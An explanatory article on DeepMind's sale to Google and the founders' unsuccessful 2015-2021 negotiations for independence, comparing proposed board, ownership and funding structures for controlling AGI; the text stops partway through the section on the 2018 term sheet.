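# DeepMind's failed bid for independence from Google, and the case that the 2023 merger was necessary for AGI

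## DeepMind, its sale to Google and the promises attached

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014. Between 2015 and 2021 the founders tried and failed to negotiate a legal structure that would keep their most powerful technology out of the sole control of Google's shareholders. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its own AI research team in California, to form Google DeepMind. Its leaders have since presented the merger, and the Gemini family of AI models that followed, as the way to reach advanced AI that benefits humanity. Judging that claim requires knowing what the founders wanted in 2010 and what Google agreed to in 2014.

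### The founders and their aim

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across every major kind of mental task. The technology site 9to5Google contrasts it with applied AI, which can solve only the one task its makers built it for. In 2010 few people thought AGI worth pursuing. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation based on more than 80 interviews, describes a field that had worked for half a century without coming close to the human brain.

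Hassabis had been a chess prodigy, at one time the second-best under-14 player in the world. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published a biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, in 2026, described his early career at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. At about sixteen Hassabis wrote the software for a computer game that sold more than five million copies, then turned down a large cheque from his employer so that he could study computer science at Cambridge. His first company, Elixir, tried to put early AI into games, and by Mallaby's account it failed because Hassabis demanded too much of the engineers. He later trained as a neuroscientist. Legg was the other scientist among the founders, and Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that the two men met at a lecture on AI safety. Suleyman was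 not a scientist. According to the Berggruen Institute's short biography, *Mustafa Suleyman*, he left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service and then worked on policy for the Mayor of London.

An interviewer for Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) described the founders' plan to Hassabis as solving intelligence and then solving everything else. The founders thought AGI was so valuable because a machine that could do science as well as people might find cures for diseases or ways to slow climate change, and they would not need to choose in advance which problem to work on. The same abilities could also make it dangerous. All three founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose circle warned that machines might do things their creators never intended, and that people might be unable to stop machines more intelligent than themselves.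 The founders concluded that people who understood the danger should be the ones building the technology. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that he saw no contradiction in this, since the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" and never to halt development.

A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography quotes passages on what some AI thinkers call the "singleton" scenario, in which a single project builds the first superintelligent system and no rival is close behind. Hassabis thought this was the best chance of a safe outcome. He imagined elite scientists working at a secluded research centre, something like the Manhattan Project. If there is only one project, whoever has the final say over it also has the final say over AGI. On this view, who owns the laboratory is a safety question, which makes the belief important to the later fight over control.

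### Why the laboratory sold

DeepMind had scientists and a very long-term goal but no product. Its first major investor was Peter Thiel, the technology financier, whose firm put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Mallaby says this bought half the company. Elon Musk followed with $5 million. Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, reports that Musk had described Mars to Hassabis as a refuge for human consciousness if civilisation collapsed, and that Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of threats. According to Isaacson, Musk invested partly to keep an eye on the work. But Thiel's partners kept asking where the product was, and by late 2012 Thiel had decided against putting in more money.

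That same year, the cost of hiring researchers jumped. Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor whose neural network had just set a new standard in recognising images, auctioned himself and two graduate students. DeepMind bid but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against dangerous uses of its work. Metz and colleagues report that the auction helped change his mind. He also needed computing power on a scale that only a few companies had.

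DeepMind had three potential buyers, including Google and Musk. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, wanted the company after seeing one of its programs teach itself to play Atari games. Musk also tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk had no serious computing power. When Musk learned that Google was close to a deal, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop it. During a party in Los Angeles, they shut themselves in a closet and spent an hour on a call with Hassabis. According to Isaacson, Musk told Hassabis that Page must not be the one to control AI's future.

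Facebook offered the founders more than Google did, and the sources give different reasons for their refusal. Metz and colleagues say that Mark Zuckerberg would not accept the founders' conditions on how the technology could be used and overseen. Mallaby says that Hassabis tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3-D printing, and lost interest when he found Zuckerberg just as excited about those as about AI. Both accounts may well be true, but they leave open how much the conditions mattered to the founders compared with finding a buyer who shared their view of AI's importance and could pay for the computers.

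Accounts of the price Google paid for DeepMind differ. Fortune (2023) gives $500 million, Metz and colleagues give $650 million, and Mallaby gives £400 million, which he converts to $658 million. The last two nearly agree, so about $650 million seems the safer figure.

Mallaby thinks DeepMind had to sell. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that the research needed too much capital for an independent company, and that the founders had in effect persuaded Californians to spend nearly a billion dollars a year on research in London. The LessWrong review disagrees, citing OpenAI and Anthropic, which later raised enough money without selling themselves outright. OpenAI, however, took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, and Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. These cases suggest that a laboratory could avoid an outright sale, but they give much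 less reason to think it could do without the large technology companies.

### What Google promised

According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted that nobody use DeepMind technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. In later accounts, the ban also covers surveillance. (Google's public pledge, adopted in 2018 and dropped in February 2025, was narrower. It ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but not other military work.) DeepMind also stayed in London as a separate operation, with Hassabis in charge.

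The fullest claim that these promises were binding comes from Hal Hodson. His 2019 article in *1843*, a magazine from the publisher of The Economist, reported that the sale came with a written agreement on who would control AGI. According to Futurism's summary of the article, the safeguards and review boards set up at the sale meant that any AGI DeepMind built could stay with Hassabis and his team instead of becoming another Google technology.

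That would be a remarkable concession from a company that had just paid for the whole of DeepMind, and there are reasons for caution. The parties have not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell how it defines AGI, who decides when it has been achieved, or what happens if Google disagrees. A right of this kind also has no effect until AGI exists, and some of Hodson's sources doubted that DeepMind would ever get there. In the meantime, Google would own the laboratory, pay its staff and supply its computers. The founders also spent the next six years asking for a new structure, which they would have had little reason to do if they had felt sure of a legal right to control AGI.

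### The meeting at SpaceX

The oversight board met on 14 August 2015, some nineteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. The fullest account is in ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a longer version of the Times investigation, which relies on three people familiar with the meeting. Google sent Page, his co-founder Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt. Musk was there, along with Reid Hoffman, a technology investor who had worked with him at PayPal, and Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. (Isaacson's chronology puts the meeting before May 2015. The Times account gives an exact day, and is probably the one to trust.)

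The founders reported that their work was progressing and that the technology carried serious risks. Suleyman then gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He predicted an explosion of disinformation and the loss of countless jobs, and he expected the public to blame Google for taking people's livelihoods. He argued that Google would have to share its wealth with those who could no longer find work, through a universal basic income. Musk agreed. Schmidt called the worries completely overblown, and Page sided with him, saying that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed.

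Little in that exchange concerned the board's job of overseeing AGI. None of the accounts mentions a vote or a decision, and it is hard to see what the members could have decided. Google already owned DeepMind outright, and three of its most senior people attended as members of a board that was supposed to be independent of them. Page and Musk had fallen out a few weeks earlier, at Musk's birthday party, over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, and Page had called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans. Musk left the SpaceX meeting thinking the board was a sham, according to Isaacson, and it never met again.

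The outside members had conflicts of their own. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind and been turned down, and he was by then discussing a competitor. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* open with a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, told Musk that if someone was going to build AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That summer Musk, Altman and several researchers had dinner at a hotel in Menlo Park, and in December they announced OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory. Hoffman and Thiel were among the backers. In an email to Greg Brockman, another of the founders, Musk pressed for a public funding commitment of $1 billion, arguing that $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Hinton's auction, from Google.

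Fortune (2023) reported that Musk later told an interviewer he had acted because Google had perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers and almost unlimited money, and because Page did not care about safety. In Mallaby's telling, Hassabis believed he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to double-cross him. The May email complicates both accounts because it shows that the idea of a rival predated the meeting, so a better meeting might not have prevented OpenAI. It also shows that Musk was already talking about how to compete with DeepMind when he attended the meeting to oversee it.

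In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman proposed a similar safeguard for OpenAI, with by-laws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. DeepMind now had a well-funded competitor, which ended Hassabis's hope of a single project. DeepMind's own oversight board had stopped meeting, but outsiders could not tell, because neither DeepMind nor Google would say who sat on it. When a reporter asked about the board in January 2016, Hassabis answered that DeepMind had convened it and that it was "progressing very well".

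### Alphabet and its bets

On 10 August 2015, four days before the SpaceX meeting, Google announced a reorganisation that gave DeepMind's founders another way to think about independence. Google would become one of several companies under a new parent, Alphabet, and would keep search, advertising, YouTube and the Android phone system. Ventures far from that core, such as Calico, which studies ageing, would become separate companies with their own chief executives. Alphabet's accounts list these ventures as "Other Bets", and people came to call each one a bet.

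A bet had more freedom than a department of Google because it answered to Alphabet and did not need to serve Google's products. But Alphabet could still change its leadership or budget, or move it back into Google, as it did with the home-device maker Nest in 2018. Becoming a bet would therefore have moved DeepMind somewhat further from Google's daily business but left AGI under the same ultimate owners, so the founders later asked for more independence, including a nine-seat board on which Alphabet would hold only three seats.

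Four people on Google's side recur in this account. Page became Alphabet's chief executive and Brin its president, and the two co-founders together held a majority of the shareholder votes. Sundar Pichai, previously in charge of Google's products, became chief executive of Google and in December 2019 also succeeded Page at Alphabet. David Drummond was Alphabet's chief legal officer until early 2020.

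### The evidence

Much of what the public knows about the negotiations comes from a Wall Street Journal report of May 2021, which relied on anonymous sources. The report can establish that talks took place and roughly what the parties discussed, but readers cannot tell which side the sources were on or check their memory against a document. Mallaby's book is better sourced. He spent more than thirty hours with Hassabis and spoke to about a hundred other people, including, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, the "estranged cofounder". The book is the best available source on what Hassabis wanted and believed. But Hassabis is an interested party, and he gave these interviews over the nearly four years before the book appeared, when the talks had already failed and he had good reason to make peace with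 the result. He disliked the chapter on his attempts to leave Google, so it is unlikely to be simply his own version. Where Mallaby and the Journal agree, they are probably right, although they may have spoken to some of the same people. Company statements are reliable for dates and the official position at the time, but not for anything Google or DeepMind preferred to keep private, as the January 2016 answer about the ethics board shows.

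## The ownership and board structures DeepMind proposed

From January 2014 DeepMind was an ordinary private company with one shareholder, Google. A sole shareholder can choose the directors, set the budget, and sell or close the company. The founders had negotiated one limit on that power at the sale, the agreement on AGI. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, calls it the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement and reports that senior London barristers drafted it. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology but gave the founders no secure power over the company itself. One of Hodson's sources said that all three founders sat on the Ethics Board.

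Between 2015 and 2021, DeepMind and Google considered several ways to change DeepMind's ownership and governance. DeepMind could become an Alphabet "bet", a subsidiary separate from Google, with a mixed board, or it could become a company with no shareholders. Google could also spin out the research and keep the applied work. If none of these worked, the founders could leave with outside funding.

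Most of the detail comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* and from Parmy Olson, the journalist who wrote the Wall Street Journal report of 2021 and later *Supremacy*, a book about Hassabis and Altman. Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the drafts, so outsiders know roughly who would have sat on which board and who would have paid, but much less about the clauses, which tend to determine whether such arrangements succeed. DeepMind's one public comment, in The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, was that it had explored "different structures within the Alphabet group". That phrase fits the plan to become an Alphabet "bet", but it is an odd way to describe a company that nobody owns, and it does not cover leaving Alphabet.

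### An Alphabet bet with nine directors

The mildest design would have made DeepMind an Alphabet "bet", a company separate from Google that Alphabet would continue to fund. Olson told the podcast Keen On America that after the 2015 reorganisation the founders heard they could spin out this way, much as Verily, a life-sciences company, and Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, had done. The new element was a 3-3-3 board, with three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

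With nine directors, a motion needs five votes. If DeepMind's three vote one way and Alphabet's three vote the other, each side needs two of the three independents. If each independent were as likely to side with DeepMind as with Alphabet, the founders would have had an even chance of winning any open dispute with Alphabet, a far better position than that of managers facing a sole shareholder.

The calculation changes if one side picks the independents. If Alphabet fills one of the three seats with someone who will always support it, it has four votes and needs only one of the two remaining independents. DeepMind needs both, so its chance of winning drops from one in two to one in four. If Alphabet fills two of the seats with loyal supporters, it has five votes, which is a majority. DeepMind would gain the same advantage by choosing the independents, which is presumably why Alphabet would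 not have wanted it to. If each side picks one loyal independent, the board divides four against four and the remaining independent decides every contested question about AGI.

Control of the board would have depended not just on the number of seats but on who nominated the independent directors, whether the other side could veto a nominee, how long the independents served and who could dismiss them. Those rules do not seem to be public.

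It is also unclear what would have happened by default when the board failed to agree. Suppose one independent member of the nine-person board abstained and the other two split, leaving a four-to-four tie. The tie would block deployment of a system if Google needed the board's approval, but allow it if Google could deploy unless the board objected. For a board meant to prevent dangerous deployments, a rule requiring prior approval might be more valuable than an extra seat.

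The blocs might not have stayed united, either. Suleyman lost his management role at DeepMind in 2019 and then became a vice-president at Google. If he had been one of DeepMind's three directors, somebody would have had to decide whether a Google executive could keep the seat, and on a board split three against three, that decision could have determined the outcome of later votes.

A balanced board also gives limited legal protection when one shareholder owns the whole company. Under the Companies Act 2006, which governs British companies, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote. Alphabet would have held all the shares, so it could have replaced any directors who outvoted it, unless it had signed a contract giving up that power or the company's rules had given some directors special voting rights.

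### What nine votes could not control

Even a secure board governs only what its own company has. DeepMind had very little that did not depend on Google.

DeepMind's dependence on its parent was plainest in its finances. Lanxon (2019) reported in *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* that DeepMind had £1.04 billion in debts due within the year, including an £883 million loan from its parent. It could keep operating because its parent had promised in writing to support it for at least another year. The following year, according to Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020), Google cancelled a £1.1 billion loan, and DeepMind's parent again promised at least one year of funding. This is a normal way to run a subsidiary, but a board that needs its funder to renew such a promise every year will think carefully before defying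 it.

Google also owned the computers, so a board of nine directors could have voted to delay a product but would still have depended on Google for data centres. Staff contracts may have posed a similar problem. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024), which covers 2023, states that other Alphabet companies directly employed its whole workforce, and lists those companies' possible failure to attract and keep talent among the risks to the business. It is unclear how much of the workforce was employed this way when the founders were negotiating. If all of it was, a newly independent DeepMind would have had no employees until several hundred people signed new contracts.

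DeepMind may have been in a stronger position on patents and code. Hodson reports that the terms of the 2014 sale stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of the laboratory's intellectual property. But Google would still have had to transfer or license any patents registered in its name, and DeepMind's board could not have compelled it to do either.

A 3-3-3 board would therefore have been much better able to withhold a system than to build one. Five votes would have been enough to withhold a system without Google's help, at least while it was still inside DeepMind, but training the next one would have required Google's chips and money. For people who mainly feared a reckless deployment, the power to withhold mattered most, though Google could have responded to refusals it disliked by cutting DeepMind's funding the following year.

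### A company with no shareholders

Under the founders' more ambitious design, DeepMind would have had no shareholder and become what they called a global interest company. Olson described it to Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, as something like the United Nations or a large charity, with an ethics board in charge if the laboratory ever reached AGI. Its legal form would have been a company limited by guarantee, which is common in Britain for clubs, charities and professional bodies.

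Most British companies are limited by shares, which means that if the company fails, investors lose only what they paid for their shares. A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to contribute a fixed sum, often as little as £1, if the company closes with debts. Company Law Club's *What is a company limited by guarantee* explains that the members control the company much as shareholders would, but have no stake they can sell. Alphabet could not have bought such a company in the ordinary way, because there would have been no shares to buy.

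In practice, a guarantee company can rarely pay dividends. According to Company Law Club, the Companies Act does not forbid these companies to distribute profits, and the ban usually comes from the company's own articles, the document that sets out its purposes and rules. Members can change the articles, normally with three-quarters of the votes, although a company can make particular clauses harder to alter. Under the normal rule, a ban on paying profits to Google, or a clause reserving AGI for the benefit of humanity, would have lasted for as long as a little over a quarter of the members voted to keep it.

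The articles also affect what directors must do. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, the present directors state that they have tried to promote the company's long-term success. In an ordinary company, success legally means benefit to the shareholders, with some regard for staff, customers and the wider community. If a company has other purposes, section 172 requires its directors to pursue them. Directors of a global interest company could therefore have cited the articles as evidence that blocking a profitable but dangerous product was their duty, whereas directors of today's DeepMind would have to argue that blocking it was good for the company.

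That is a real gain, but directors owe these duties to the company, and in practice it is the members who can enforce them or vote the directors out. A member of the public who thought DeepMind was endangering humanity could not have sued. Enforcement would therefore have depended on who the members were, which is much less clear than who might have sat on the board. If Alphabet had held a third of the memberships and DeepMind another third, the members would have been divided in the same way as the 3-3-3 board. Many guarantee companies avoid this problem by making the directors the only members. With nobody above it, the board would have been protected from Google, but also from anyone else who thought it had made a terrible mistake.

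The founders wanted prominent public figures as directors. Olson told Hendrix that they approached Barack Obama and Al Gore, along with people connected to the UN and various universities, and that some agreed to serve. Google would have found it embarrassing to overrule a former president, and such people do not need a technology company's fees. But these directors would have had to rely on DeepMind's own researchers to tell them what a system could do and whether it was safe. A board like this is well suited to deciding who should benefit from AGI, but seems less suited to deciding, on a deadline, whether to release a particular model.

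The founders' term "global interest company" resembles the name of an existing British form, the community interest company. The government's explanatory notes on the Act's *General Introductory Provisions* say that form is meant for social enterprises, and section 6 of the Act, *Community interest companies*, allows a company limited by guarantee to adopt it. But "global interest company" has no meaning in British law, so the founders would have had to define the global interest themselves in the company's articles and persuade Google to accept the definition.

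### The problem of employee stock

DeepMind's advisers listed employee stock among the gains from leaving Google. Staff at a Google subsidiary can receive Alphabet shares, but the price of those shares depends mainly on advertising and would barely move if DeepMind did something extraordinary. A separate company could offer researchers shares whose value depended on their own work, as start-ups do.

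A company limited by guarantee cannot do this. The Act's *General introductory provisions* (2012) forbid such a company to have share capital, and the ban has applied in Great Britain since December 1980. It also applies if the articles divide the undertaking into "interests" of any kind, because the law treats these as share capital even when the articles do not specify their number or value.

The same rule would have affected outside backers. Company Law Club's *Companies Limited by Guarantee* notes that these companies can borrow but have trouble raising funds because they cannot issue shares. A billionaire could have given or lent money to a global interest company, but could not have bought shares in it.

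The published accounts do not resolve the tension. The guarantee company could have owned a second company, limited by shares, and given staff a minority holding in it. OpenAI did something similar in 2019, when it placed a company with investors beneath its nonprofit. But this would have reintroduced shareholders and given every researcher a financial reason to want products released. DeepMind could instead have paid cash bonuses tied to scientific results. Or the advisers may have been listing the general attractions of independence before anyone had settled on a legal form. This last explanation may well be correct. If so, the founders were promoting independence to their staff and the public by appealing to both a start-up's rewards and a charity's restraint, which conflicted.

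### Pichai's split plan

In 2017 Pichai suggested dividing the laboratory. DeepMind's research would have become a separate company outside Google. Its applied work, meaning the teams that turned research into things Google could use, would have moved into Google itself. A technology licence would have connected the two. (The Wall Street Journal's list of options, as Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind*, summarises it, includes a "partial spinout" put forward by DeepMind's leaders. That may be a version of the same idea or a different one.)

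A licence is a contract that lets one company use technology that another owns. Under the split plan, the licence would have mattered more than the board because it would have determined what Google could do without the research company's permission. If it had covered everything the research company ever invented, Google could have deployed an AGI system even if the research company's directors objected. If it had covered only named technologies, or had excluded AGI, the directors could have refused to hand over a dangerous system. Google's executives would still have decided whether to release anything already licensed. The public descriptions of the plan do not make clear which kind of licence Pichai had in mind, so it is impossible to tell whether the offer was generous.

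DeepMind earned its income from applied work, so the division would also have taken most of that income away from the research company. Hodson reports that DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million in 2017 for services such as software to cool Google's data centres, and Bloomberg also mentions a program that improved travel times on Google Maps. By 2019 DeepMind's income had reached £265.5 million, a little over a third of what it spent. Once the applied teams had moved to Google, the research company would still have had to pay its expensive scientists, and it would have depended on the licence fee from Google to survive.

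Pichai's plan gave each side what it seems to have cared about most. Google would have secured the products, while Hassabis would have kept the research. He would have lost the product work, but that interested him less than it did Suleyman, who led the division that made software for hospitals. The plan was probably the least stable of the proposed designs, since modern AI research and products use the same models and often the same people, but that was harder to see in 2017.

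### DeepMind's costs and the $15 billion term sheet

All these plans needed a great deal of money. DeepMind filed annual accounts, so the sums under discussion can be checked against what it spent.

| Year | Income | Profit or loss | Costs | Costs in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54m | loss of £302m | about £357m | about $0.46bn |
| 2018 | £103m | loss of £470m | about £573m | about $0.74bn |
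| 2019 | £266m | loss of £477m | about £742m | about $0.96bn |
| 2022 | £1,081m | profit of £61m | £1,010m | about $1.31bn |

The costs for 2017 to 2019 are estimates, each the sum of that year's loss and income, and the dollar figures assume $1.30 to the pound. Hodson gives the 2017 loss as £282 million and Lanxon gives it as £302 million, but the difference doesn't affect the conclusions here. The 2019 estimate agrees with Mallaby's figure of nearly a billion dollars a year.

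Most of this was spent on staff. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* puts staff and related costs at £468 million in 2019, or roughly £468,000 ($610,000) for each of about 1,000 employees.

DeepMind's turnover in 2022 was payment from other Alphabet companies for research and development, so the laboratory moved from loss to profit because its owner paid it more. That profit is therefore weak evidence that DeepMind could have supported itself. Its costs are a better guide to the funding it would have needed as an independent company.

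In 2018 Google signed a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that precedes the full contracts. Olson told Keen On America that Google agreed to fund the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years, "as a kind of endowment". Paid in equal instalments, this would have been $1.5 billion a year, about twice DeepMind's costs in 2018 and one and a half times its costs in 2019. It would have covered the 2022 costs with about $200 million to spare. In 2023, the year of the merger, expenses rose to £1,391 million, or about $1.8 billion, which was more than the instalment, though savings from earlier years could have filled the gap. The deal would also have replaced twelve-month promises with a ten-year one. Judged by the filed accounts, it was a serious offer.

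The accounts record what other Alphabet companies charged DeepMind, which may differ from what an outsider would pay. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 attributes a £277 million fall in expenses in a single year to lower charges from other companies in the group. If an independent DeepMind had rented computers at market prices, $1.5 billion might have bought much less than the accounts suggest.

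The other reason is the word "endowment". A university's endowment is money that it already holds and invests, and the donor cannot take it back. Had Google handed over $15 billion at the start, DeepMind could have invested it at 4% and drawn $600 million a year for ever. That was less than DeepMind spent in 2018, but nobody could have stopped the income. With ten annual payments, Google could instead have delayed one, disputed the conditions, or offered to renegotiate in the year when DeepMind most needed a new data centre. Term sheets also do not usually bind the parties to complete the deal, and Google did not complete this one.

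### The walk-away plan

The last design did not need Google's agreement. If the talks failed, the founders would leave, and they sought $5 billion in pledges from outside backers to fund their departure. According to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Mallaby's book, Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go.

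Hoffman's $1 billion pledge was a fifth of the target and more than a quarter of his fortune of about $3.8 billion, so he is unlikely to have made it lightly. He had sat on the oversight board that met once at SpaceX, had then backed OpenAI, and now offered to fund OpenAI's main rival. But DeepMind still needed $4 billion, and few people can give away money on that scale. A pledge can also be hard to honour, particularly when much of the donor's wealth is in shares that he would have to sell first.

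The $5 billion would have run out in the second half of 2022 if the founders had left at the start of 2018 with all of DeepMind's staff and spent what DeepMind actually spent, assuming costs rose smoothly between 2019 and 2022. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the cost of competing rose sharply. The estimate leaves out any income, as well as the cost of buying computers without Google's help. Five billion dollars was enough to start a first-rate laboratory but probably not to reach AGI, and the founders would have had to seek more money from investors within about four years.

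It is not clear who would have owned the new laboratory. If it had been a company limited by guarantee, its backers would have had to give or lend their money, and a loan of this size would have given them considerable influence. If it had issued shares to them, this handful of technology investors would have replaced Google as its owners, and the founders would have needed a new version of the 3-3-3 board to restrain them.

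The founders also could not have taken DeepMind itself, because Google owned it. Unless Google agreed to sell, they could only resign and hope that colleagues would follow. Hodson thought many might, because they were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. This strengthened the founders' threat to leave, since Google had reason to fear losing those researchers to a competitor. But the researchers would have given up Alphabet's pay, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed by two years the date on which the founders could leave with their full money from the 2014 sale. If Google had agreed to sell, even if DeepMind had only refunded the 2014 purchase price and repaid the £883 million loan, that would have used about $1.8 billion, more than a third of the fund, before any spending on staff or computing.

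The new laboratory's directors could have stopped its own deployments, but they would have had no say over what stayed at Google. Google would have kept the old company, its code and patents, the staff who chose to stay, and Google Brain. By leaving, Hassabis would also have added another competitor to a race he had hoped to avoid.

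## How the talks ran from 2015 to 2021 and why they failed

The founders never carried out their plan to walk away. They negotiated with Google for about six years, under the code name Project Mario, and seemed close to a deal three times. Page and Hassabis agreed on a first term sheet in 2016, the founders announced the separation to their staff in June 2017, and Google signed a term sheet in early 2018. None of these efforts produced a final agreement, and in April 2021 Hassabis told the lab that the talks were over.

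Mallaby gives more exact dates for the early years. Olson (2025), in *Dominavimas*, the Lithuanian edition of *Supremacy*, draws heavily on former DeepMind staff, so the book is the better source on how the laboratory reacted to the news and what happened after 2019. However, many of these former staff were disappointed.

### An offer from Google

Google itself seems to have first suggested that DeepMind might separate from it. Mallaby traces the idea to Don Harrison, who ran Google's acquisitions and raised it in 2015, the year of the Alphabet reorganisation. Olson dates the offer to more than two years after DeepMind's sale, which would be 2016. The dates may differ because Harrison mentioned the idea in conversation before Google's leaders proposed it to the founders. Under the proposal, DeepMind would become an Alphabet company and report its own profits and losses.

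Suleyman tried to prove that DeepMind could support itself as a business. He built a division called Applied, which looked for uses of DeepMind's methods in health care, energy and robotics. A separate team of about twenty researchers, DeepMind for Google, worked to improve ad targeting and YouTube's recommendations. Someone familiar with the contracts told Olson that Google had agreed to give DeepMind half of whatever such improvements earned. Hundreds of other researchers kept working on AGI and did not have to think about products.

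The flaw in this strategy is easier to see in hindsight. If Applied failed, DeepMind would look like a research institute that could not survive without Google, but if Applied succeeded, Google would have more to lose by letting DeepMind go.

Page was an ally of Hassabis and promised the founders that he would help them become independent of Google. Former employees remember that whenever Pichai pressed DeepMind to do more for Google, Hassabis appealed directly to Page and got what he wanted. According to Mallaby, the talks between Page and Hassabis led to the 2016 term sheet.

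Objections followed in November 2016. Google's executives told the founders that they had dropped the plan to make DeepMind an Alphabet company, according to Olson, who gives no date but is probably describing the same reversal. AI had become more important to Google's business, and so had DeepMind. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had beaten the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and more than 200 million people had watched. Hodson counts such favourable publicity among DeepMind's main sources of leverage over Google. It probably was, but Google's executives could also see from it how valuable the company they were about to give up was.

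Google's leaders reassured the founders and promised to look for a compromise. In January 2017 the two sides met at Asilomar, a Californian conference centre where AI researchers had gathered to discuss principles for safe AI, and at Google's headquarters. Pichai then proposed his split plan. Google would have kept the applied work, which fitted the reason it had given for changing its mind, and Suleyman would have lost the division he had built to win DeepMind its freedom.

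### The announcement at Aviemore

That spring Google also wanted DeepMind's help in China. Google had pulled out of the country in 2010 over hacking and censorship, and its executives now hoped that AlphaGo would ease its return, as visiting table tennis players had eased relations between China and the United States in 1971. They asked DeepMind to play Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world. According to former employees, Hassabis was uneasy, because a win would show a machine crushing yet another human champion and a loss would end the excitement from Korea. He persuaded Pichai to present the match as a test of a new version that needed only one computer. AlphaGo won all three games at Wuzhen in May 2017, but almost nobody in China could watch, because the broadcast was blocked. Google got very little from the trip except, in Olson's judgement, further proof of DeepMind's value to Alphabet.

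A few weeks later Hassabis and Suleyman took DeepMind's staff to Aviemore, a resort in the Scottish Highlands, and told them that the company was going to separate from Google. Olson puts the trip in May, with more than 300 people present, while Mallaby puts it in June, with about 500. June is more likely, because the trip came some weeks after the match in Wuzhen, which ended on 27 May.

The founders said that DeepMind would become a global interest company. Google would keep some of the shares and receive an exclusive licence, and the separation would be complete by a date in September. (It is unclear how Google could have been part-owner of what the founders also called a nonprofit.)

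People who were there told Olson that the staff were delighted. They would keep a technology company's pay and perks while working on the world's biggest problems instead of Google's commercial interests.

Ten days later, by Mallaby's account, Google returned a draft marked with its own changes. The founders had announced the separation before its terms were settled. Olson attributes this to Hassabis's confidence in the plan. Hassabis may also have hoped that the announcement would make it harder for Google to refuse, since a refusal would now disappoint several hundred researchers whom other companies wanted to hire. If so, the tactic worked badly, because Google kept bargaining and Hassabis had to explain every delay to his staff.

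He and Suleyman also asked the staff to keep the plan secret, even from one another. Managers sometimes asked people to use a code name such as "watermelon", or to write only on encrypted services such as Signal, and some advised against mentioning the subject in Gmail. The reason may have been that Google, the other party to the negotiation, ran their email, though researchers assumed that the secrecy had to do with dangerous uses of their technology.

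### A signed term sheet and a long wait

In early 2018, after a board presentation, Google signed a term sheet. The two books' accounts of this are hard to reconcile. Olson describes a single document, which promised $15 billion over ten years ($16 billion in a later chapter), and does so before recounting the trip to Scotland. Mallaby describes one term sheet in 2016 and another in 2018. If Google had put the money in writing by June 2017, the announcement at Aviemore was optimistic but reasonable. If the money came only in 2018, the founders had promised their staff independence before Google had agreed to pay for it. Mallaby's sequence is more detailed, so the second, less flattering version seems more likely.

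Hassabis liked to tell colleagues that Pichai had signed the document himself. It did not bind Google, but the founders prepared as though it did. They hired investment bankers and two London law firms, and consulted a leading specialist in commercial disputes who had worked on deals for Shell, Vodafone and the mining company BHP Billiton. They invited eminent people, including a former head of the CIA, to become trustees.

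Managers kept telling staff that the separation was six months away, and engineers began to doubt that it would ever come. They also noticed that their leaders could not answer fairly simple questions about it. Suleyman wanted the new rules to be legally binding on Google, but neither he nor anyone else could explain how that would work, such as whether DeepMind could sue if Google later put its technology to military use. Managers asked staff to draft guidelines forbidding harmful uses of their AI, but nobody could say exactly which uses counted as harmful.

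At the time, Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to footage from military drones, and it gave up the contract only after mass protests by its employees. The affair made DeepMind's researchers more anxious about who would control their work. Some also began to wonder about the founders, who seemed to expect Google to keep paying for AGI while letting them decide what happened to it.

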